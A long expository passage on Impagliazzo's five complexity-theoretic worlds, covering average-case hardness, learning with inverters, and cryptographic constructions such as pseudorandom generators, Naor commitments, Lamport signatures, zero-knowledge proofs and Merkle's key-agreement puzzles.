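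If P = NP, a page of code that anyone could write today solves NP search problems in polynomial time, but the constant factor in its running time may be enormous. If the shortest fast solver has 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, the constant is 2^1000, or about 10^301. In that case the inhabitants do know the algorithm, as Impagliazzo assumes, but it is too slow to use.

Universal search also keeps running forever when there is no certificate. Someone who knew k and the exponent could stop it after the right time and conclude that none exists, but the method reveals neither number. The bank's search would eventually find a breach if one existed, but to learn that there is no breach, the bank needs a solver with a known time limit.

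A solver that takes n^100 steps would also have no practical use. Finding a 256-bit signing key would take it about 256^100 = 2^800 steps, whereas trying every key takes only 2^256 attempts. The solver becomes faster than trying every key only at about 1,000 bits, where both methods are infeasible. Signatures, commitments and encryption would remain as secure as before, and the circuit designer and the bank would gain nothing.

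Later work can lower an algorithm's exponent, however. The first polynomial-time test for prime numbers, announced in 2002, took about n^12 steps, and later versions take about n^6. An NP solver that took n^6 steps would find the 256-bit key in about 2^48 steps, or a little over three days at a billion steps per second.

### Heuristica: the price of thinking up a problem

In Heuristica, the solver fails on some instances, but finding one of them takes about as much work as solving it. Practical problems presumably don't come from an adversary willing to do that work, so Impagliazzo first suggests that Heuristica is as good as Algorithmica for all practical purposes. He then gives two reasons to doubt this.

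One is that solving time can depend on how long it took to think up the problem. A person who spends months arriving at a problem is in effect a slow sampler, and the solver's time is only guaranteed to be polynomial in the sampler's time. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as posing it, and that each solution leads to the next problem. The time to pose a problem then includes all the work on the earlier ones:

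| Problem | Time to pose it | Time to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 2T |
| 2 | 3T | 6T |
| 3 | 9T | 18T |
| 4 | 27T | 54T |

(Impagliazzo's paper gives 10T and 20T for the third problem, but 3T and 6T add up to 9T.) The tenth problem takes 3^9 · T, or 19,683T, to pose. If the first took an hour to pose, the tenth takes more than two years. In Algorithmica, solving time depends only on the length of the problem, so the tenth is no harder than the first if it is equally long.

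Doubling is a mild assumption. If solving a problem takes the square of the time it takes to pose, and the first problem takes 1,000 steps to pose, the next three take about 10^6, 10^12 and 10^24 steps. This is a worst case, though, because the definition of Heuristica doesn't require each new problem to be as hard as it could be. A chain of ordinary research problems might consist mostly of easy ones.

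The other reason concerns tasks that need the solver twice, such as finding the smallest circuit. In Heuristica, the equivalence test works on most circuits that an efficient process produces. But the designer needs it to work on the smallest circuit for each function, and nobody knows how to produce those efficiently, so they could be the rare instances on which the test fails. Impagliazzo therefore considers it a central question whether problems with several nested layers of NP questions are easy on average whenever NP problems are.

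Checking the payment program needs only one layer, so the bank is better off than the designer. If the programmer wrote the program in the ordinary way, the check will probably succeed. A programmer who wants the check to fail must search for a hard instance, and that search takes about as much computing as the bank would need to solve the instance.

### Algorithms that admit failure and algorithms that err

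Levin's kind of solver is always right but occasionally slow. Impagliazzo shows that such a solver is equivalent to an algorithm that always finishes on time but occasionally outputs a question mark instead of an answer.

To turn an algorithm that is sometimes slow into one that sometimes admits failure, the user stops it after a time limit and prints a question mark if it has not finished. If the original algorithm meets Levin's definition, a limit polynomial in n and 1/δ keeps the fraction of inputs that get a question mark below δ. For the reverse conversion, the user runs the algorithm that admits failure with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it gives an answer. Few inputs need many rounds, so long running times are rare enough to satisfy Levin's definition.

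A weaker kind of algorithm also finishes on time but gives wrong answers on a small fraction of inputs, without warning. The user can catch a false certificate by checking it, but cannot tell a wrong "no" from a right one. The bank may therefore accept a program that breaks the rule, whereas an algorithm that outputs a question mark when it fails lets the bank refuse those programs and accept only safe ones.

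Impagliazzo did not know whether NP problems that are easy on average in the weaker sense are also easy in the stronger one. Bogdanov and Trevisan say that almost all the other results in their survey rest on reductions that preserve easiness in either sense, so much of the theory works for both.

### Learning in Heuristica

An average-case assumption gives a learning guarantee that covers every case. Shuichi Hirahara proved that if NP problems are easy on average in the stronger sense, an efficient algorithm can estimate, for every string, the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given time. *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, uses this result to build a learner that works for every function a small circuit can compute, with examples drawn from any samplable distribution.

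The learner uses the fact that a rule makes data compressible. Suppose it is given 10,000 cases, each labeled yes or no. Random labels take about 10,000 bits to describe, on top of the description of the cases, while labels determined by a 2,000-bit program take only about 2,000. Estimating the length of the shortest program that produces the data therefore shows whether there is a rule.

Andrew Yao's argument shows that a test that detects a rule can also be used to predict labels. The argument starts with random labels and replaces them with the true ones, one at a time. At some position, the replacement must affect the test's output, so the output there differs between a true label and a false one. The learner puts a new case at that position and uses the test's output to guess its label.

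The learner doesn't know the right position, so it picks one at random. With 10,000 labels, the argument guarantees a success rate of only about 50.005 per cent, even if the test is perfect. That is enough, because a method called boosting combines many predictors that are slightly better than chance into an accurate one.

### Pessiland: hard problems without answers

In Pessiland, nobody can produce a hard problem together with its answer, because an inverter can recover random bits that lead to both. For example, given a network made by the recipe that hides a three-colouring, the inverter returns random bits from which the recipe would have produced that network, and those bits also yield a three-colouring.

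Those bits include a choice of colours, and since the recipe never joins two points of the same colour, the colouring must be valid, though it may differ from the secret one. Networks that are hard to colour can therefore come only from processes that do not produce a colouring along the way.

In this world, a deliberate flaw in the payment program can be easier to find than an accidental one. If a dishonest programmer uses an efficient process to generate the program together with an input that breaks the rule, an inspector who knows the process can invert it and find such an input. If the flaw is an honest mistake, there may be no process to invert, and finding the flaw may be infeasible.

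Impagliazzo expects science in Pessiland to progress slowly, as it does in our world, through unsatisfactory rules of thumb and a better understanding of each subject. But its inhabitants would have a few remarkable general-purpose algorithms, all built from inverters. One inverter would be enough for all functions, because Levin constructed a single function that is one-way if any function is.

### Predicting an unknown process

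A learner can use an inverter to predict labels directly. Suppose an efficient process generates each case together with its label, and the learner knows the process. For a new case, a distributional inverter samples random bits that would have produced it, and the learner takes the label those bits produce. The majority label over many repetitions is close to the best possible guess.

In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin suggested that the learner need not know the process, but they published no details. Hirahara and Nanashima supplied them in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). Their method runs random bits as a program on a universal computer, one that can run any program. The chance that these bits begin with a particular program of s bits is 1/2^s, so regular outputs, which have short programs, are far more likely than others. To predict how a sequence continues, the inverter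 samples a random program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and the learner lets that program keep running.

The predictions are good because the true process is one of the possible programs. If its description has s bits, the learner assigns the observed sequence a probability at most about 2^s times lower than the true process does, which is a total loss of at most about s bits. Each prediction that is off by more than ε adds at least about ε² bits to this loss on average, so at most about s/ε² predictions can be that far off. For a process of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 100,000 such predictions, or one in ten if the sequence has a million entries.

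Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum showed in 2006 that without one-way functions, an eavesdropper who listens long enough to two people who share a secret can imitate one of them so well that the other cannot tell the difference. Their eavesdropper had to know the two parties' algorithms. Hirahara and Nanashima removed this requirement, so keeping the algorithms secret does not prevent this imitation.

They also reduced the number of messages she must observe from about s/(ε^4 · δ²) to about s/(ε² · δ), where s is the length of the secret and δ is the fraction of moments at which the imitation may fail. With a 128-bit secret and both error rates at 0.1, the number falls from 128 million messages to 128,000, ignoring constant factors. A shared password in Pessiland therefore stops being secure after enough use.

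The method can fail because inverters work only on typical outputs. The learner's running time grows exponentially with what Hirahara and Nanashima call computational depth, which is roughly the number of bits by which a string's description could shrink if running time did not matter. An efficient process produces very deep strings only with tiny probability, so the learner succeeds if an efficient process also chose the secret. It might fail if choosing the secret took far longer than the learner runs.

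Heuristica does not have this loophole. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) constructed a predictor that works there for every efficient process with a short description, however its designer found it. The predictor samples a program that must reproduce a short recent part of the past and may freely consult the long part before it. The depth of the whole sequence is spread over many such short stretches, so most of them add little depth and sampling stays fast.

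### Rules and compression in Pessiland

A learner in Pessiland can predict well without being able to state a short rule, because finding a rule of a prescribed simple form can be as hard as any NP problem. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) studied how closely an efficient algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest program that fits most of the examples.

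The answer depends on ℓ, the number of bits of hint that an algorithm with unlimited time needs to generate an example. For example, if the labels come from a random function, ℓ is 1, because the algorithm can pick the case itself and needs a hint only for the label. In Pessiland, efficient algorithms can estimate the length of the shortest program to within a factor of a constant times ℓ on typical instances, but not to within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ.

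Inverters also compress data. Suppose a pseudorandom generator, an efficient algorithm whose output looks random, stretches a 100-bit seed to 1,000 bits. If the generator is secure, no efficient method can compress its output to anywhere near 100 bits. In Pessiland, an inverter finds a seed that produces the same output, and that seed serves as the compressed file. More generally, Impagliazzo cites a method that compresses strings almost to their entropy, the lowest average length possible without losing information. The user only needs to know the process that produces the strings.

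Prediction and compression are closely linked in every world. Hirahara and Nanashima proved, without any unproven assumption, that an efficient algorithm can predict most bits of a sequence well exactly when time-limited programs can encode the sequence, block by block, in little more than its entropy. They also describe a family of efficient predictors that anyone could program today. Like Levin's search, it can match any efficient method that exists, here for predicting the next bit with constant accuracy, but it may be too slow to use in practice.

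*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey from October 2026, places five learning tasks between Heuristica and Pessiland. They range in difficulty from guessing labels slightly better than chance, when an efficient process has picked the rule at random, to predicting sequences generated by any unknown efficient process. All five are feasible in Heuristica, and none is feasible if one-way functions exist. Researchers do not know exactly which standard assumption corresponds to each task, or whether an efficient way to estimate the length of the shortest program would make all NP problems easy on average.

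The learning tasks that these worlds make possible require a learner that works for every function a small circuit can compute, including those that cryptographers design to look random. Nobody has shown that any system in use can do this, so the success of machine learning is not evidence that we live in a world without one-way functions.

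## Minicrypt: signatures, commitments and proofs from one-way functions

In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist. They are enough to build signatures, commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and encryption with a short shared key, but as far as anyone knows, not key agreement between strangers. Most of these tools start from a pseudorandom generator. Minicrypt's only known benefit for ordinary computing, which Impagliazzo mentions, is that a randomized algorithm can draw its random choices from such a generator and so use far less true randomness.

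### From a one-way function to a pseudorandom generator

A pseudorandom generator G stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one, except with negligible advantage. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) proved that generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. The easy direction is that generators imply one-way functions, because anyone who could invert G could recognise its outputs.

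The other direction has a short proof if f is a one-way permutation, meaning that it maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. The generator takes two random n-bit strings x and r and outputs f(x), r and one extra bit b. The bit b is 1 if x has an odd number of ones at the positions where r has a 1, and 0 otherwise. If x = 1011 and r = 0110, then r selects the second and third bits of x, which are 0 and 1, so b = 1. With n = 128, 256 random bits go in and 257 come out.

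The first 256 of these bits are perfectly random. They also determine x, and therefore b, but no efficient algorithm can guess b noticeably better than a coin toss. Suppose an algorithm guessed b correctly for 90 per cent of all r. An attacker could run it on a random r and then on the same r with the first bit flipped. The two correct answers differ exactly when the first bit of x is 1. Both guesses are right at least 80 per cent of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of r reveals that bit. Repeating this for the other positions recovers all of x, which inverts f.

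Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed in 1989 that an algorithm with a much smaller advantage is also enough. If the algorithm is right more often than wrong by a margin of δ, their method produces a list of about 1/δ² candidates that contains x with probability at least one half. The attacker checks each candidate by computing f on it.

One extra bit per run is enough because the generator can run repeatedly on its own output. Each round outputs one of the 257 bits and uses the other 256 as the next seed, so a million rounds turn 256 random bits into a million bits. A test that could distinguish the long string from random bits could also be used to distinguish the output of a single round, with about a millionth of the original advantage.

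A general one-way function causes two difficulties. Its outputs may look far from random, and many inputs may share an output. When inputs share an output, f(x) does not determine x, so b may be truly random given the rest of the output. The generator then only passes on randomness it received.

Håstad and colleagues therefore add a hash of x that is i bits long. If about 2^i inputs share the output f(x), the hash and f(x) together nearly determine x, and b again looks random even though it is nearly determined too. The right i may be unknown, so the construction picks i at random and is right with probability about 1/n. On average, the output then appears to contain more randomness than it does, by on the order of 1/n of a bit.

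Combining many independent copies makes this small surplus large, and further hash functions condense the combined output into bits that look uniformly random. The paper gives two versions of the construction. The more direct one uses 2,000 · n^6 copies of f, or about 9 · 10^15 for n = 128, and its seed has on the order of n^10 bits. The other chains the steps together and needs a seed on the order of n^34 bits. Håstad and colleagues call both unsuitable for practice and would accept a seed of about n^2 bits.

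*Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* (Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan, 2013) gives a simpler construction with better parameters. Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* shows that about n^4 · (log n)^2 bits are enough if f meets a stronger hardness requirement. For n = 128, that is still 13 billion bits, ignoring constant factors.

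Nobody has shown that the construction must be so inefficient. A black-box construction uses a tool only through its inputs and outputs, and its security proof uses the attacker in the same way. Holenstein and Sinha, in *Constructing a Pseudorandom Generator Requires an Almost Linear Number of Calls*, proved that every black-box generator must call the one-way function at least on the order of n/log n times, but for n = 128 that is only about 18 calls. Much more efficient constructions already exist for functions where every output has roughly the same known number of inputs, which is the case for almost all functions that researchers believe to be one-way. Engineers usually skip the construction and assume that the output of a fast cipher such as AES looks random.

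### Encryption with a short shared key

Two parties who share a seed can use the generator's output as a one-time pad, flipping each message bit where the output has a 1. According to de Haan, an n-bit seed is then enough for messages of n^c bits, for any fixed c. The parties still have to exchange the seed beforehand through a secure channel.

The scheme fails if they use the same output twice. An eavesdropper who compares the two encrypted messages sees where the originals differ, because the flips cancel. Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali solved this problem in the 1980s with a pseudorandom function, which turns one key into a practically unlimited supply of numbered seeds.

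The pseudorandom function takes a secret key and a number, and uses a generator that doubles the length of its input. It applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the result if the number's first bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half and chooses again using the second bit, and so on. A 128-bit number takes 128 applications and leads to one of 2^128 outputs. To anyone without the key, these outputs look random and unrelated, so the parties can encrypt each message with the output for a new number and send the number openly.

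### Naor's commitment

Naor's *Bit commitment using pseudorandomness* (1991) builds a commitment from a generator G that stretches n-bit seeds to 3n bits. To commit to a single bit, the parties take these steps:

1. The receiver picks a random string R of 3n bits and sends it.
2. The sender picks a random seed s. If her bit is 0, she sends G(s). If it is 1, she sends G(s) XOR R, which is G(s) with every bit flipped where R has a 1.
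3. To open the commitment, she reveals her bit and s, and the receiver repeats the calculation.

A cheating sender wants a string that she can open as either 0 or 1. She needs two seeds s and s′ such that G(s) equals G(s′) XOR R, or equivalently, R equals G(s) XOR G(s′). Each pair of seeds satisfies this for only one value of R. There are 2^n seeds, so at most 2^(2n) values of R allow her to cheat. The receiver draws R from 2^(3n) strings, so the probability that he draws one of those values is at most 2^(−n).

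With n = 128, R has 384 bits and the probability is at most 2^(−128), or about 3 in 10^39. The proof relies only on counting seeds, so binding is statistical and holds even if G's output is not pseudorandom.

Hiding does depend on G. Flipping a fixed set of bits in a truly random string leaves it random, so G(s) and G(s) XOR R both look random to an efficient receiver, whatever R he sent. He gains nothing by choosing R dishonestly. If he sends only zeros, for example, the two kinds of commitment become identical, which only lets the sender change her mind. The sender, however, must have no influence on R. Because the count covers all pairs of seeds at once, a single R can serve for any number of commitments, and several receivers can share it if they all trust that it is random.

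Committing to a long text bit by bit multiplies its length by 384. The sender can instead commit bit by bit to a 128-bit key and send the text encrypted with the generator's output for that key. The commitment fixes the key, which determines how the encrypted text decrypts. The overhead is 128 · 384 = 49,152 bits, or 6,144 bytes, however long the text is.

A sender whose secret must stay hidden for decades may prefer the opposite combination, statistical hiding and computational binding. Iftach Haitner, Minh-Huyen Nguyen, Shien Jin Ong, Omer Reingold and Salil Vadhan showed in 2009 that such commitments can also be built from any one-way function. The number of message rounds in their protocol grows polynomially with n.

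### A signature for a single message

Leslie Lamport's 1979 signature scheme uses a one-way function f directly. To prepare to sign one 256-bit message, the signer draws 512 random secrets of 256 bits each, two for every position in the message, one standing for a 0 and the other for a 1. She applies f to all of them and publishes the results, which take 512 · 32 = 16,384 bytes if each output is also 256 bits long.

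To sign, she reveals the secret that stands for the message's bit at each position. The signature is 256 · 32 = 8,192 bytes long. Anyone can check it by applying f to the revealed secrets and comparing the results with the public key.

A forger who has seen one signature and wants to sign a different message needs a new secret for at least one position, which means finding an input that f maps to the published value. Somebody who wants to invert f on a value y can use this forger. He generates a key honestly but puts y in one of the 512 places, chosen at random. Half the time, he can sign the message that the forger requests without knowing an input for y. The forged message differs from the requested one in at least one position, so y is at such a position with probability at least 1/256. If it is, the forgery contains an input that f maps to y. A forger who succeeds with probability p therefore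 yields an inverter that succeeds with probability at least p/512.

The scheme breaks if the owner signs twice with the same key. Two random messages differ in about 128 positions, and at each of these the forger has both secrets. He can use either one at each position and so sign about 2^128 messages.

### Signing many messages with one public key

An owner who wants to sign more messages could publish a single one-time public key, use it to sign two new public keys, use each of those to sign two more, and so on. The keys form a tree, and those at the bottom sign the actual messages. The obstacle is that each public key is 131,072 bits long, but a key can sign only 256 bits.

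She must therefore shrink the new keys to a short digest before signing them, so that nobody can find other keys with the same digest. Naor and Yung defined a suitable kind of hash function in *Universal One-Way Hash Functions and their Cryptographic Applications* in 1989. In Victor Shoup's wording, an attacker first chooses a message x, then receives a random function h from the family. No efficient attacker may have more than a negligible probability of finding a different message x′ with h(x′) = h(x). The owner fixes the new keys first, then draws h, and signs both the digest and the description of h.

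If f is a one-way permutation, a single step builds such a family. The function computes f(x) and then applies a random hash that merges the n-bit strings in pairs, leaving n − 1 bits. Finding a match is hard because it would invert f. Someone who wants to invert f on a value z can let the attacker choose x, then pick a hash at random among those that merge f(x) with z. The only other input with the same digest is the one that f maps to z, so that input is the match the attacker must find. The proof works because the attacker commits to x before the hash is drawn. Repeating the step with fresh hashes shortens the digest further.

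For a general one-way function this can fail completely. Rompel, in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures*, gives the example of a function that applies a one-way permutation to the first half of its input and ignores the second half. It is one-way, but anyone can find another input with the same output by changing the second half. His construction removes such easy matches in several stages:

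1. He places random hash functions before and after f. Many matches may still be easy to find, but a noticeable share of them are now provably as hard to find as inverting f.
2. He runs 2n^5 copies side by side. A match for the whole is easy only if it is easy in every copy, so the easy ones become an exponentially small share of all matches. If they made up half of the matches in a single copy, for instance, they would make up only 1 in 2^100 in a hundred copies.
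3. He restricts the inputs to a random subset so small that it almost certainly contains no easy match for a given input.
4. Another hash shortens the output. The right size for the subset is unknown, so he builds a version for each of about n^2 sizes and joins their outputs. A match must then work in every version, including the one with the right size.

The result proves what is possible but does not give a usable scheme. A one-way function on 128 bits gives a padded input length of n = 649 in Rompel's notation, and the function in the second stage then takes inputs of about 8 · 10^16 bits, or nearly ten million gigabytes.

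Haitner, Holenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Inaccessible entropy II*, replaced the first stages with a simpler, more efficient idea. They consider the function that outputs only the first i bits of f(x), for a random i. Given x, finding another input that agrees on these bits may be easy, but sampling nearly uniformly from all such inputs is hard. Anyone who could do this could invert f on a value y one bit at a time. They would start with any input and keep sampling new ones that agree on the bits of y matched so far, until one also matched the next bit.

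With a practical hash function, the tree itself is usable. Suppose it has 40 levels below the public key, with 2^40 keys at the bottom, enough for about a trillion messages. If h and the digest together fit into 256 bits, each level adds 40,960 bytes to every message's signature, for two public keys and a one-time signature, and the total is about 1.6 megabytes. Later designs have much smaller signatures. SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that the American standards institute NIST adopted in 2024, has signatures of roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes.

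The owner can derive all trillion keys from a single secret with the pseudorandom function described above, so she does not have to store them. She must still avoid signing two messages with the same bottom key. If she picks bottom keys at random from 2^40, she is likely to repeat one after about a million signatures. With 256 levels, the 256 bits of the message can determine the path through the tree, so different messages always reach different keys and she needs no record of used keys.

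### A proof that reveals only that a colouring exists

Commitments also yield zero-knowledge proofs for every problem in NP. Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson gave the construction for three-colourings in a paper published in 1991. The prover knows a three-colouring of a network and wants to convince the checker that one exists without showing him any of it. One round consists of four steps:

1. She swaps the three colours at random, for example by turning all red points blue, all blue points green and all green points red. There are six ways to do this, including leaving the colours as they are.
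2. She commits to the new colour of each point separately and sends all the commitments.
3. The checker picks one line at random.
4. She opens the commitments for the two points that it joins. He accepts the round if they contain two different valid colours.

If no three-colouring exists, at least one line must join points that fail the test, whatever the prover commits to. In a network with 1,000 lines, the checker picks such a line with probability at least 1/1,000, so a cheating prover passes one round with probability at most 0.999. Roughly 27,700 rounds reduce her chance of passing them all to at most about 2^(−40), or one in a trillion, since 0.999^27,700 is about 2^(−40). With Naor's commitments, this protects the checker even from a prover with unlimited computing power.

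The checker sees only two different colours per round, and he learns nothing from them because the prover reshuffles the colours each time. The checker could have produced a record of the round himself by guessing which line he would pick, committing to two random different colours for its ends and committing to arbitrary colours for all other points. If he then picks another line, he discards the attempt and starts again. He needs about 1,000 attempts per round. He cannot tell the commitments to arbitrary colours from commitments to a real colouring, but only as long as he cannot break their hiding.

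This argument works only if the rounds take place one after another. If the prover sent the commitments for all 27,700 rounds at once, he would have to guess 27,700 lines correctly in a single attempt.

Because three-colouring is NP-complete, the prover can translate any NP statement into a network and turn her certificate for the statement into a colouring. The ministry that committed to a withdrawal date can prove this way that the date falls within the current year. The statement is that some date this year, together with some random bits, produces the commitment the neighbour already holds, and the certificate is the date and the bits.

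If the network has 500 points and each colour takes two bits, Naor's scheme uses 2 · 500 · 384 = 384,000 bits per round, or 48 kilobytes, and about 1.3 gigabytes over 27,700 rounds. An arbitrator needs the same number of rounds of his own to be convinced. The known ways to produce a single proof for all readers require stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions.

If the prover uses the statistically hiding commitments from 2009 instead, even a later reader with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the colouring from the record. However, a prover who can break the binding during the conversation can convince the verifier of a false statement.

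### A function that is one-way if any function is

All these constructions need a particular function f, but the definition of Minicrypt guarantees only that one exists. Levin gave an explicit function that is one-way if any one-way function exists. A simple version divides its input into m pieces and takes the first m programs from a list of all programs, ordered by length. It runs each program on a different piece for at most n² steps, where n is the length of the piece, and outputs all the results.

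Suppose some function f is one-way and a program on the list computes it within the time limit. An attacker could then use any inverter for Levin's function to invert f. To invert f on a value y, the attacker puts y in place of that program's result, fills in the other results by running the other programs on random pieces, and runs the inverter on the combined output.

The time limit does not permanently exclude any candidate. If f needs n^3 steps, a modified version can take about n^3 extra input bits and copy them unchanged to its output. This version is as hard to invert as f, but its input is long enough that it runs within the limit.

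Anyone could therefore apply Rompel's construction to Levin's function and get an explicit signature scheme that is secure if any signature scheme is. The scheme would be unusable, however, because the function is guaranteed to be hard to invert only when m is large enough to include a program for a one-way function. If the shortest such program has 1,000 bits, it is at about position 2^1000 on the list, so the input would need about 2^1000 pieces. Levin's universal search in Algorithmica is impractical for the same reason.

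The idea is practical on a small scale. Someone with three candidate one-way functions who does not know which to trust can apply each to a separate random input and publish all three results. The combined function is one-way if at least one of the candidates is.

### Short commitments to long records

Suppose a ministry wants to commit to a one-gigabyte archive by publishing a 32-byte digest. It should later be able to open the commitment only to that archive. This requires a collision-resistant hash function, for which nobody can find two different inputs with the same digest.

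*On the Design of Provably-Secure Cryptographic Hash Functions* contrasts collision resistance, where the attacker knows the function before he chooses either input, with Naor and Yung's weaker requirement, where he must choose one input before he learns the function. The weaker requirement is enough for signatures, because the owner draws h after the text is fixed, but not for the ministry's digest. The neighbour cannot draw h after the archive is fixed, because he cannot know it is fixed until he holds the digest. If he announces h first, the ministry can look for two archives with the same digest and decide later which one to open.

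Collision-resistant functions follow from some specific assumptions. Pedersen's commitment is one such function, because a collision would give two openings of the same commitment, which together reveal the secret exponent.

In 1998 Daniel Simon proved that no black-box construction can turn every one-way function into a collision-resistant hash function. He described an oracle that accepts any function, picks a random input x and returns it with a random input x′ that has the same output. If the function shortens its input substantially, x and x′ will almost always differ, so the oracle can find collisions in any hash function. But Simon showed that one-way permutations can still exist even when attackers can use this oracle. An attacker who wants to invert one on a given y cannot steer the oracle towards y, because x is chosen at random.

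A black-box construction of a collision-resistant hash function from a one-way permutation would have to work even in the presence of this oracle, but the oracle would break the resulting hash function. The oracle does not break Naor and Yung's hash functions, because their attacker has to find a collision with an input that he has already chosen.

Simon's result does not rule out constructions that use the one-way function's program code, so collision-resistant functions might still exist in every version of Minicrypt, but nobody has found such a construction. SHA-256, a hash function that many systems use for 32-byte digests, relies on the separate assumption that nobody can find a collision much faster than blind search, which takes roughly 2^128 attempts. A ministry that assumes only that one-way functions exist can still commit to its archive with Naor's scheme and an encrypted copy,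 but it has to send the whole gigabyte.

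## Cryptomania: secret keys between strangers and joint computation

In Minicrypt, two parties who share a short key can encrypt as many messages as they like, but they need a secure channel to share that key. In Cryptomania, they can create the key by talking in public. Cryptographers call the parties Alice and Bob and the eavesdropper Eve.

### Why one-way functions do not seem to be enough

Alice's only advantage over Eve is that she knows her own random bits. *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (Impagliazzo and Rudich, 1990) gives a short proof that this advantage disappears if P = NP. Eve takes the finished conversation and picks at random among all the computations by which Alice could have produced her side of it. Alice's real computation is also a random one among these, so Eve finds Bob's key exactly as often as Alice does. A distributional inverter can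 sample these computations almost as well, so key agreement also fails in Heuristica and Pessiland.

One-way functions can stop Eve from sampling Alice's bits, but they don't give Alice and Bob a way to agree on a key. If a function merely scrambles its input, the two can rely only on getting the same output when they happen to choose the same input.

### Merkle's puzzles

Ralph Merkle used this coincidence in 1974, in a course project at Berkeley that his instructor rejected. Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, describe his protocol with a random function H, which assigns a random string to every number from 1 to n² and which everyone can evaluate:

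1. Alice picks 10n different numbers from this range at random and sends Bob their outputs under H.
2. Bob picks 10n numbers of his own and sends Alice their outputs.
3. Both look for an output that appears in both lists. The number behind the first match is their key.

On average the lists have (10n)²/n² = 100 outputs in common, and the chance that they have none is below 2^(−100). Eve also sees which output matches, but she has to find the number that produced it. Since H is random, she can only try numbers one by one, which takes n²/2 attempts on average.

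With n = 2^30, Alice and Bob each evaluate H about 10 billion times, and Eve evaluates it about 6 · 10^17 times. At a billion evaluations per second, Alice and Bob each need 11 seconds and Eve needs 18 years. Up to constant factors, Alice and Bob each take 2^30 steps and Eve takes 2^60.

The name "puzzles" comes from a variant Merkle published in 1978. Alice sends n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve and contains a secret. Bob solves one at random and sends back a hash of its secret, so Alice knows which one he chose. Eve doesn't know which one it was, so she has to solve the puzzles one by one, which takes on the order of n² steps.

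The gap becomes more useful as computers get faster. If everyone's computer becomes 1,000 times faster, Alice and Bob can make n 1,000 times larger and still finish in 11 seconds. Eve then has a million times as much work and needs 18,000 years.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. If each output has 128 bits, each list in the example takes up about 170 gigabytes. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) describes Merkle's puzzles as probably impractical because the number of bits the honest parties have to send is roughly equal to the number of evaluations they make.

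A quantum computer would also close the gap. Grover's search algorithm finds one number among n² in about n steps, so Eve would do no more work than Alice. According to Barak and Mahmoody, another protocol for ordinary computers forces a quantum eavesdropper to take nearly n^1.5 steps.

Real users would have to replace the random function with a concrete one. Eli Biham, Yaron Goren and Yuval Ishai proved that sufficiently strong one-way functions preserve almost all of the quadratic gap. In some versions of Minicrypt, two strangers could therefore agree on a secret that an eavesdropper could learn only by doing nearly the square of the strangers' work. Key agreement in the strict sense requires every polynomial-time attacker to fail, so this does not qualify.

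### The limit on black-box constructions

Impagliazzo and Rudich showed in 1989 that no key agreement protocol can force Eve to spend more than polynomial time if its security depends only on a random function. They consider a setting in which P = NP but everyone can consult an oracle for a random permutation, which is as hard to invert as a function can be. Signatures, commitments, encryption with a shared key and even collision-resistant hash functions exist in this setting, but they prove that key agreement does not.

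Eve cannot simply sample a computation for Alice here, because Alice and Bob may have put the same question to the oracle, as they do in Merkle's protocol. She therefore looks for the questions they have in common:

1. After each message, she samples a computation by which the speaker could have produced it and makes up any oracle answers that she doesn't know.
2. She puts all the questions from this simulated computation to the real oracle and records the true answers.
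3. She repeats both steps many times before the next message.

A question that Alice is likely to have asked will soon turn up in one of Eve's simulations, so by the end Eve probably knows every question that Alice and Bob both asked. She then knows everything that links Alice's computation to Bob's, and she can find the key by sampling, as she would without the oracle. If Alice and Bob each ask n questions, Eve needs to ask about n^6 · log n.

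This left room for useful protocols, since, as Barak and Mahmoody point out, one that takes 10^9 operations to run and 10^54 to break could be good enough for many applications. They ruled out such a protocol with an attack that needs only on the order of n² questions, so Merkle's quadratic gap is the best possible in this model.

Suppose the improved Eve asks a question whenever, given everything she knows so far, there is at least a 1 in 100n chance that Alice or Bob has asked it, and asks no others. Alice and Bob ask at most 2n questions in total, so Eve asks at most 2n · 100n = 200n² on average. The difficult part of the proof is showing that she misses few shared questions, since each message can create new links between Alice's computation and Bob's.

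Barak and Mahmoody count only questions to the oracle and place no limit on Eve's other computation. Their result therefore does not restrict protocols that combine a random-looking function with some other hard problem.

Therefore, no black-box construction can turn every one-way function into a key agreement protocol. The result also rules out such constructions of public-key encryption and oblivious transfer, because both yield key agreement. According to *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives*, most security proofs in cryptography are black-box.

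A construction that uses the one-way function's program code remains possible. Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one such construction for a different task. In the identification scheme of Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, each person publishes f(x) as an identity and proves in zero knowledge that she knows x. This works for any one-way function f, because she can translate its program into a three-colouring problem. If f is an oracle, there is no program to translate, and the scheme fails. Nobody has found a similar construction for key agreement. Impagliazzo and Rudich's result also does not apply to particular one-way functions with additional structure, such as those that public-key cryptography uses today.

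### How people would manage in Minicrypt

If strangers cannot agree on a key in public, they have to exchange one in person or go through someone they both trust. This is a small inconvenience for two governments with embassies, because an envoy can carry a 16-byte key across the border once and a pseudorandom function can turn it into keys for all later messages. Governments with the right equipment could also distribute keys by quantum signals, without relying on a computationally hard problem.

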